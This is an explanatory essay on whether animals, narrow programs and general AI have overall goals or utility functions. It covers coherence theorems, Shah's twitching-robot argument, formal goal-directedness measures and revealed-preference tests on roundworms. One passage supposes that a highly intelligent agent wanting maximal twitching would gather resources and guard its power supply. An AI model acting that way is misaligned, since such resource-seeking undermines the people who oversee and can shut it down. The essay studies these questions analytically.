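# Do animals and narrow programs have overall goals, and should general AI be expected to have them?

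## What having a goal can mean

A hungry cat looks for food. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, plays moves in order to win. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers describe both kinds of behaviour as goal-directed, which is uncontroversial in everyday speech, but they disagree about what the description implies. The cat may have a goal, or it may only have a set of routines that usually end in food, and the same doubt applies to AlphaGo. If either does have a goal, it is a further question whether it also has an overall goal, meaning one ranking of the ways the world could be that governs everything it does.

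*Goal-Directedness*, a reference page on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. This definition depends heavily on what counts as trying. A more testable definition is that a goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, and would act differently to bring about if circumstances changed. For example, food is a good candidate for a cat's goal if the cat looks for another way into the kitchen when the door is shut, and a poor candidate if it walks into the door again and again.

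An outcome is whatever a choice leads to, such as a full stomach or a lost game. A world state is a description of how the world is at one time, and a history is a whole sequence of states and actions. Suppose a cat could either catch a mouse and eat it, or find the same mouse dead and eat it. An hour later, the world state may be almost the same in both cases, although the histories differ. A cat that likes hunting has a reason to prefer catching the mouse, but a cat with preferences only about world states has no reason to prefer either history.

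### From preferences to a utility function

A preference is a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out two basic conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as desirable as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. An agent that violates transitivity can lose money through a series of trades. If it starts with A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a trader can charge it a small fee to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, leaving it with A again and less money.

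Completeness is either trivial or doubtful, depending on what a preference is. Many economists infer preferences from what an agent chose when it could have had something else. These "revealed preferences" are automatically complete, because the agent always ends up doing something. If preferences are judgements, completeness is much more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

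If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, it is possible to assign each option a number that matches its place in the ranking, with higher numbers for better options. This assignment is called a utility function. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 900, 7 and 0.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used choices among gambles, which they called lotteries, to make the numbers represent more than a ranking. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok gets 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, but Bangkok is always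 three quarters of the way up. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would get 4.

Their theorem concerns an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same chance of some third thing C leaves that order unchanged.

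The preferences of an agent meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function U exists such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

U(L) = E[U(o)] = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

where the lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂, and so on. In words, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their chances.

The proof works like the holiday example. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. By continuity, the agent values every outcome in between the same as some lottery over those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching lottery. Every gamble then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst, and the agent prefers the gamble where that chance is higher.

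The conditions are demanding enough that people break them. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so making both choices violates independence. No utility function over money won fits both choices. A utility function can fit them if it treats getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 as a different outcome from just getting nothing.

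Much therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes how Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined two definitions of coherence (freedom from contradictory preferences), one for preferences over states and the other for preferences over whole trajectories of states. If whole trajectories count as outcomes, every behaviour fits some utility function.

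Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a fitting function exists, but not that the agent contains it, knows it or could calculate it. The function is constructed from the agent's preferences and summarises them. A second encyclopedia article, *Decision Theory* on encyclopedia.com, makes the same point about rational people, who act as if they maximise expected utility but need not do so explicitly. In the comments under chaosmage's *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only* (2017), an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader concluded from the theorem that a general AI "has to have" a utility function. Another, Lumifer, replied that the theorem shows only that, if the AI obeys the axioms, a function describing its preferences exists somewhere in the space of mathematical functions.

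### Three senses of "has a utility function"

A system can have a goal in three senses. In the descriptive sense, some utility function describes its behaviour. In the predictive sense, attributing a utility function to the system helps to predict its behaviour. In the internal sense, the system represents a utility function and uses it to choose. The theorem concerns only the descriptive sense.

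The predictive sense owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the design stance, in which people predict a system, such as a toaster, from what it was built to do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it, and proposes a numerical measure based on that view. The measure can score a system against one known utility function or against a class of candidates. The paper defines the score within a causal model because pursuing a goal means having a particular effect on the surroundings.

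According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), this measure gives unintuitive results in pathological cases and is impossible to compute in others. Ngo worries more generally that the intentional stance works only for an observer who already knows what goals a system is likely to have. People know what goals a cat is likely to have, but they know much less about the likely goals of a very large neural network.

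For the internal sense, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates why someone might want such a definition with two noughts-and-crosses players. One reads the rules and searches ahead for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a giant table. They can play identically on the ordinary board, so you can't tell them apart from a record of their games, but only the player that searches can adapt if the rules change.

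Defining goals by what a system represents internally is also difficult. Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If it doesn't represent goals that way, the definition would exclude people, which would be odd. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also finds that goal-directed systems are hard to distinguish from other systems on mechanistic accounts.

A thermostat fits some senses of having a goal much better than others. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. A utility function that peaks at a room temperature of 19 degrees describes this behaviour fairly well. It also has some predictive use, since anyone who thinks the thermostat "wants" 19 degrees will expect the heating to come on when a window blows open. But if someone holds a candle under the strip, the heating goes off even in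 a freezing room. An observer who understands the strip can predict both cases correctly, so talk of wanting adds nothing for that observer. The thermostat hardly has a goal in the internal sense. The setting on the dial is arguably a represented target, but the thermostat never compares ways of reaching it.

Conversely, a weak chess program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions by a crude rule has a utility function inside it and uses that function for every move. But we may still predict its play badly if we assume it is trying to win, because it keeps falling into traps three moves deep.

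### What a system is for, and what it is after

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what evolution, training or an engineer selected it to do well, from any goal the system itself has. Insects can build complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and no ant needs to have the society as its goal. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes a related distinction between having a function and having a goal. A heart can perform its function well or badly, but it is not an agent. Butlin does not count thermostats as agents either, although they have an internal state that tracks low temperature and causes heating.

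Ngo and Butlin disagree about programs trained to play games. Ngo thinks that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, probably had competence without comprehension, much as image classifiers do. Butlin agrees that an image classifier has no goal, because it learns the correct label for each picture separately and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A program trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, acts, receives a reward such as a change in the game score, and then faces a new situation that its action helped to produce. It can therefore learn to make a move that earns nothing now but helps it score points later. Butlin thinks that learning from such connections makes a system an agent with goals, even if it has no representation of where its actions lead.

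Ngo and Butlin could agree on every fact about how a program behaves and how its makers trained it, and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Ngo asks whether the program understands its objective and how its actions serve it, while Butlin asks how it came to act as it does. Butlin's standard is easier to meet. It is also easier to check, since engineers know how they trained their programs, but it is less useful for predicting what the program would do in a new environment.

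A system that has a goal by both standards may still have it in only one domain. AlphaGo contains a network that estimates how likely a board position is to end in a win, and faul sname (2023), in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, interprets this as an estimate of expected utility. The estimate covers only positions on a Go board, not events outside the game such as a power cut or the opponent going home. An overall utility function would have to cover those events too, because it is a single function over states of the whole world that accounts for every choice the system makes.

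The standard theoretical example of such an agent is AIXI. This idealised agent ranks all possible courses of events and chooses the best. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out that this design requires a built-in function that can consistently score any world state, and argues that such a function is extremely difficult or impossible to build for complex real-world goals.

The cat wants food, warmth, sleep and safety, but having many wants does not rule out a single overall utility function. Oscar_Cunningham, commenting on chaosmage's essay, gives the example of a shopper who may take any ten fruits and whose utility is the square root of the number of oranges plus the square root of the number of apples. Ten oranges score about 3.2 and five of each score about 4.5, so the shopper takes five of each. An observer might suppose that the shopper has two separate desires. Evidence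 against a single function would have to come from trade-offs that contradict each other. Economists look for such contradictions with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a test that choices under budgets pass exactly when some utility function fits them.

People who agree on these definitions still expect opposite things of intelligent systems. In a talk that chaosmage quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky maintains that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had consistent utility functions. The usual argument for this, which Bales sets out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept trades that are certain to lose it something it values, and that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be so easy to exploit. Chaosmage finds the reverse pattern in living things, with earthworms behaving more coherently than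 cats, cats than apes, and apes than humans. Yudkowsky's position leaves open whether simpler systems also have utility functions. A stronger claim is that only a general agent, one that can achieve many different goals in many different circumstances, has an overall utility function. The rival claim is that utility functions fit simple systems better than intelligent ones.

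## A twitching robot: does every behaviour maximise something?

Imagine a robot that does nothing except twitch. It doesn't look for power when its battery runs low or move out of the way of a falling brick. Few people would say that it has a goal, but it perfectly maximises a utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses this fact to argue that a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing a goal. This challenges a common inference from coherence arguments, according to which an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept sure losses. People infer that a highly capable system will be a maximiser and will therefore pursue a goal.

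His argument has four steps:

1. Take any system, and let H be the set of histories in which it always does what it would in fact do. If a robot twitches left, left and then right, H contains only histories with exactly those three twitches.
2. Give every history in H a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0.
3. The system's own behaviour always leads to a history in H, so its expected utility is 1, which is the maximum. Any behaviour that might lead outside H has a lower expected utility.
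4. Every system therefore maximises expected utility for some utility function. Since some systems, such as the robot, are not goal-directed, maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

The utility function has to score whole histories rather than single twitches. Suppose the robot got a point for each correct twitch, and its third twitch would break its arm. It could score more by skipping that twitch and making the later ones, so a robot that broke its arm would not be maximising its score. If a single wrong move reduces the utility of the whole history to 0, the robot can't gain by skipping a twitch.

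*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that other people had noticed before Shah that any behaviour maximises something. Shah also distinguishes the robot from an agent that wants to twitch. A very intelligent agent that wanted as much twitching as possible might gather resources and guard its power supply, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous. The robot does neither. If its motor fails and it stops moving, the histories with utility 1 turn out to be ones in which the motor fails. Nobody can write down this utility function without already knowing what the robot does, so it can't be used to predict the robot's behaviour. In the descriptive sense everything has a utility function, so we learn nothing about a cat or an AI system from hearing that it has one.

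### The blue-minimizing robot

Most systems look less aimless than the twitching robot. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a machine that repeatedly rolls forward and scans its surroundings with a camera. Whenever the blue component of the image passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Someone watching it would probably conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

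Alexander then adds a grey projector that produces a blue hologram five metres in front of the robot. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. When someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot does nothing to prevent this or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence and a full understanding of holograms would not change what the robot shoots, because the program that fires the laser would stay the same.

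Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Adding exceptions for lenses and holograms could make a utility function fit its behaviour, but he compares this to overfitting a curve. Destroying blue things may have been the robot's design objective. Perhaps a government department built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms and didn't expect them to use holograms. If so, the goal belonged to the department, since the robot has only its code.

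However, shooting at a hologram is evidence against a goal only if we assume that a robot with the goal would have recognised its mistake. In the comments, Wei Dai describes another robot with the same behaviour. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot has a goal in the internal sense, along with a false belief that it never revises.

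### Paying to go round in a circle

The behaviour of an agent with circular preferences can also maximise a utility function over histories. Such an agent pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A again. Losing money this way is called a money pump, and it is the standard example of irrational behaviour.

Suppose that each swap costs a dollar, which is worth one unit of utility to the agent, and that the agent's utility depends on the time. It gains 10 units from having B at time 1, C at time 2 and A at time 3, and this pattern repeats every three steps. The first three swaps bring in 30 units and cost 3, for a net gain of 27. An agent with the same utilities that kept A throughout would gain only 10 units over that period. Paying for the swaps is therefore the better policy, and the agent that does so is consistent.

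A commuter may pay to travel from home to work, from work to the gym and from the gym back home. She ends every day where she started, with less money, but nobody thinks the bus company is exploiting a flaw in her preferences. To tell whether an agent is incoherent, we need to know more than what it paid. We also need to know what it cares about, and in particular whether it cares when it has each thing.

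### Ruling out the trivial functions

Restricting utility functions to world states would seem to exclude both the twitching robot's function and the time-dependent one, since both score histories. Shah accepts that people who use coherence arguments may intend this restriction. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether states or histories, so the restriction is an added assumption about what the system cares about, based on intuition rather than on the theorem.

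Shah also doubts that the restriction is enough, unless the states are very coarse and include only the features that humans care about. In the money pump, for example, a full description of the world includes the agent's bank balance, so the agent goes from A with 100 dollars to B with 99, then to C with 98 and to A with 97. It never returns to the same state, and a utility function that rises as the balance falls fits all its choices. A full description also includes the position of the hands on every clock, so utility can depend on the time after all.

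A milder restriction lets histories matter but gives each state a fixed value per hour, regardless of the time of day. An agent with such values would move to the best of A, B and C and stay there. The restriction would therefore make paying to go round in circles a mistake again, but it would also make it a mistake to commute between home and work.

Another reply appeals to what a system would do in other circumstances. The twitching robot would twitch the same way if someone moved or threatened it, whereas a system with a goal would adapt. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. This test doesn't exclude the trivial function, because H can include what the robot would do in every possible circumstance. It works only if "follow this exact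 policy" does not count as a goal. Shah rejects both that and "pick actions that start with the letter A" as goals, but he admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory.

A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* proposes that an action serves a goal to the extent that we can explain the action by how some outcome depends on it. The outcome cannot be the action itself, because "twitching leads to twitching" is too trivial to explain why the robot twitches.

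Ronny Fernandez relies on simplicity instead, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. One program just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and picks the one that scores highest on the robot's trivial utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. Fernandez counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as an expected utility maximiser. The choice of programming language affects the comparison, but only by a fixed amount.

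In another version of Fernandez's test, a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can predict it best by treating it as a maximiser. For example, it is usually better to predict a chess program's next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do than by working through its code on paper. Shah replies that some of his relatives' best model of their laptops is that the laptops are pursuing a goal, and that this is no reason to fear laptops. His reply works against the version that depends on the observer, but not against the version about the shortest program, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop presumably doesn't model it as having desires. However, nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program. Another commenter adds that anyone who could compare a system's behaviour with that of many possible maximisers could probably check directly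 whether the system would do anything dangerous.

### Why simplicity cannot identify the goal

Even if simplicity can show that a system has a goal, it may not show which one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine attempts to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They split a person's behaviour π into a reward function R, which scores the actions available in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

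Any reward function will fit an agent's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. A chess champion may want to win and plan well, or she may want to lose and plan so badly that she finds the best move every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favour the first explanation, because we can turn it into the second by putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

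They also describe some degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is much like the twitching robot's utility function, applied one action at a time.
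- The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are about as short as possible. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, so it cannot be much simpler than π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that we can infer preferences only with "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are.

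The informal part of their argument concerns humans. For a simple search program that plays noughts and crosses, the reasonable explanation may be as short as the degenerate ones, in which case simplicity can't identify the program's goal. Fernandez can still distinguish the search program from the twitching robot, because only the search program looks ahead. But his test doesn't show whether a system is good at pursuing an outcome or bad at avoiding it.

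### Agents and devices

Several researchers have tried to turn the comparison between explanations into a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. An observer starts by giving each description a probability of one half, watches the system, and updates with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

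Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small maze with a moving triangle and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, but sometimes takes a wrong step. The candidate devices respond only to what is directly in front of them and to their own last move. A device can face 24 situations and has four possible responses to each, so there are more than 100 trillion devices without any randomness. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

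| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

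The triangle's clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than its direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would be unlikely to get the triangle there. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards the green one. In that run, the triangle counts as an agent if the candidate agents can occasionally change their goals, and otherwise as a device.

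The circling triangle counts as a device partly because "keep circling" is not one of the four goals. In a more general version of the method, every computable reward function is a candidate, but a function that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A function that spells out a long and irregular behaviour move by move therefore gets very little weight. The observer still has to make choices that affect the result. For example, the agent descriptions are not penalised for their planning ability, and in one variant Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents more heavily to make up for this. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer.

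Orseau and colleagues' method is about prediction, so a system can count as an agent without planning. AlphaGo's policy network can propose strong moves without searching ahead. They argue that it still makes sense to describe the network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. They consider a thermostat a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting".

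*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require listing goals by hand. One version compares how likely a behaviour is under two methods. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal behaviour for it, while the second picks a behaviour at random. The more likely the behaviour is under the first method relative to the second, the more goal-directed it is. A behaviour that is optimal only for a function made to fit it scores low, because a random draw will rarely produce that function.

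They generated 10,000 small environments and trained classifiers to distinguish optimised behaviour from random behaviour. The best clue was whether the behaviour stayed in one state forever. Behaviour that scored as more goal-directed did this less often, and tended to keep more states within reach. This clue is reasonable for most randomly chosen goals, but a system whose goal is to stay where it is may look as if it has no goal.

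### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is a mouse in the middle of a grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving left or right. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better we can predict its moves by assuming it is after the cheese than by assuming it moves at random.

A mouse that is after the cheese may be clumsy, so the predictions have to cover every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, the method takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse apart from its goal and how well it does. The score of a behaviour π for a utility function U is

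MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

where D is a decision, Pa is what the mouse knows when it makes the decision, n is the number of available moves, and the sum covers all its decisions. π* is one of the predictions just described, and the maximum selects the most accurate of them. The formula subtracts the accuracy of a uniform random guess from the accuracy of that prediction.

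Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and that U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the predictions all have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The best prediction is 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the mouse always goes to the cheese, we can predict it perfectly, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two moves.

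These scores measure how strongly the behaviour supports the cheese hypothesis over coin-flipping. Ten such moves by the 80% mouse will typically give odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the cheese hypothesis, and ten by the perfect mouse will give odds of 1,024 to 1. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure does not distinguish maximising U from minimising it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign for behaviour that does worse than chance would fix this.

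The measure avoids trivial utility functions by letting the user choose which outcomes count. If the only outcome is whether anyone gets the cheese, a robot whose twitches don't affect the cheese scores 0. But if a system's own actions count as outcomes, any behaviour without randomness gets the maximum score, so according to the paper there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. Leaving out the actions may not be enough to avoid this problem. The position of the robot's arm is a state of the world, but a record of its positions is also a record of the twitches, so the robot would get a perfect score if arm positions counted as outcomes.

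### No cheese, two mice and any kind of cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise this measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so every route is equally good. They argue that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence. However, the measure gives a score of 0 in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They respond that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This doesn't damage the measure, because a score of 0 means that the moves provide no evidence of the goal, which is the right result for a mouse in an empty grid, even if it is hungry.

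They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and doubt whether the proof for the empty grid applies here. The definition still gives 0. If all moves have the same utility, only one expected utility is possible, and the most random behaviour that achieves it is a coin flip, so the two logarithms in the formula cancel out.

The objection about several agents is more serious. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that smell the same cheese, watch each other and decide at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, and the causal models behind the measure do not allow such loops. We can remove the loop by dividing the scene into short steps, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move. If we also treat one mouse's habits as a fixed part of the environment, we can score the other. But a mouse that walks away from the cheese may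 be bluffing, and to recognise a bluff its rival has to consider what the first mouse expects the rival to do. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The measure therefore works for one agent among others with fixed habits, but becomes impractical when they all try to outguess each other.

The measure does not answer the objection about how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In the grid these outcomes always occur together, so they all get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. So a mouse that eats cheese only to end its hunger will score at least as high for getting cheese as for ending its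 hunger.

One of their experiments shows the same problem. An agent had to cross a windy grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region, an optimal agent scored lower for its actual goal, because a bigger target is easier to hit by accident. They also searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, and that score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the function it was maximising. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the model the observer chooses. But an observer can still test two goals against each other by finding a situation where they lead to different behaviour. If someone blocked the nearest squares, an agent whose goal was to reach any part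 of the region would go to another part.

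## Worms, jays and frogs: are animal choices consistent?

The claim that an animal has a utility function can be proved false if researchers decide in advance what counts as an outcome. Economists do this for shoppers by counting only the goods in the basket and assuming that more of a good is better than less. They can then look for choices that no such utility function fits. Since the 1970s economists and biologists have run similar tests on animals, and the results conflict even within a single species.

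### A shopper who contradicts herself

A shopper has 8 dollars a day to spend on apples and oranges. Between Monday and Tuesday the two prices swap.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What she buys for $8 | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges | $7 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for 7 dollars and had enough left for another apple. She took 2 apples and 3 oranges instead, so she must like Monday's basket better than Tuesday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and another orange, so she must like Tuesday's basket better than Monday's. No utility function that rises with the number of apples and oranges fits both choices.

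The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to chains of choices. If the shopper picks basket x when y costs no more, she reveals that x is at least as good as y. If she also picks y when z costs no more, x is indirectly revealed to be at least as good as z. GARP requires that she then never pick z when x would have cost less. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits all of them. The outcomes must be limited to baskets, because if "three oranges on a Monday" counted as a separate outcome, the contradiction would vanish, just as scoring whole histories gave the twitching robot a utility function.

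Some contradictions are worse than others, and the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how bad they are. It relaxes the test by a factor e between 0 and 1, so that choosing x over y counts as evidence only if

cost of y ≤ e × cost of x

When e = 1, this is the ordinary test. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, and the index is the highest e at which no contradiction is left. At e = 0.9 the shopper's limit is $7.20, and the other basket costs less than that on both days, so she still contradicts herself. At e = 7/8 the limit is $7, exactly what the other basket costs. Her choices then show only that each basket is at least as good as the other, which is consistent with her liking them equally. Her index is 7/8, or 0.875, and her choices fit a person who wastes up to an eighth of her money. If the other basket had cost $4 each day, her index would have been 1/2.

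### Worms that buy bacteria

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and eats bacteria. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied GARP to its food choices in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. The worms chose between high-quality bacteria, on which they grow fast, and medium-quality bacteria, on which they grow more slowly. A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle of its body where two streams of liquid met, each carrying one of the foods, and the worm could swing its head between them.

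A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and biologists call each contraction a pump. Electrodes recorded the pumps for 12 minutes. The experiment treats pumps as money, because a worm that uses a pump in one stream can't use it in the other. The price of a food is the number of pumps it takes to swallow a given number of bacteria, so doubling their density halves the price. Suppose the better food has density 1 and the other has density 2. A worm that makes 60 pumps in the better food and 40 in the other gets 60 units of the better food and 80 of the other.

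Katzen and colleagues offered the worms seven combinations of food densities, which correspond to seven budgets. Some worms pumped much more than others, so the calculations use the share of pumps that went to each food instead of the number. Both quality and density affected what the worms ate. When the two foods were equally dense, more than half of the pumps went to the better one, but when the better food was dilute enough, most went to the worse one.

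The worms' average choices contained no violations of GARP. This was unlikely to be an accident of measurement, since 100 million simulated data sets with the same averages and scatter produced no violations either. But Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass this test 87% of the time. On a harder set of 11 budgets, which economists have used with people, random choices would pass only 6% of the time. The worms were not tested on those 11 budgets, but the researchers predicted what the worms would choose from a curve fitted to the original seven, and the predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time.

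A utility function that economists often use for human consumers also fitted the worms' choices well:

U = (β·h^ρ + (1 − β)·m^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here h and m are the amounts of high-quality and medium-quality food, β is the weight on the high-quality food, and ρ describes how readily one food can replace the other. If ρ = 1, a unit of one food is always worth the same amount of the other, and the best policy is to use every pump on the stream that gives more value per pump. The worms instead mixed their foods, which requires ρ below 1 and means they treated the foods as imperfect substitutes.

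### Learning what is good and turning towards it

These values partly depend on experience. Worms that had spent about a day on a plate with patches of both foods later preferred the better food more strongly than worms raised on ordinary laboratory bacteria. In the fitted utility function, this training raised both β and ρ. The training had no detectable effect on mutants that make very little dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward in many animals. These mutants spent as much time on food as normal worms, so a lack of exposure to food doesn't explain the difference.

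The worms got more of the preferred food by keeping their heads in it for longer, as they pumped at nearly the same rate in both streams. A crawling worm bends its head from side to side, and smells and tastes can make a bend deeper or cut it short. A smell-sensing neuron called AWC became more active when the food changed from better to worse, and earlier experiments had shown that activating this neuron cuts a head bend short. The neuron could therefore help turn the worm back towards the better food.

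Katzen and colleagues looked for signs that the worm's AWC neurons represent utility. The neurons' activity did not track the utility of what the worm ate, the worm's preference or the value of either food. It was strongest when the two foods were about equally dense. They suggest that AWC neurons encode changes in relative food quality, and that other neurons supply the rest of the signal.

The worm could pass GARP without representing utility anywhere. It would pass if the share of pumps it spends on the better food never fell when that food became relatively cheaper. Suppose two budget lines cross, and the better food is relatively cheaper on line B than on line A. The worm's choices would contradict each other only if it took more of the better food on line A than at the crossing point, and less on line B. But on line B it spends at least as large a share of its pumps on the better food,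 and each of those pumps brings in more of it. So it gets more of the better food on line B than on line A, and the contradiction can't occur. With only two goods, a longer chain of choices can't contradict itself unless some pair does, so this rule guarantees a pass.

The worm has a utility function in the descriptive sense, but the experiment gives no evidence that it has one in the internal sense. It is also unclear what purpose the function serves. A worm maximising its intake of the better food would have stayed in that stream. One maximising total food would have stayed in the denser stream, as would one maximising growth, by a simple estimate. The worm may use both streams because the foods contain different nutrients, or because sampling both helps it notice sooner when one improves. It may also be unable to stop a head bend quickly enough to stay on one side.

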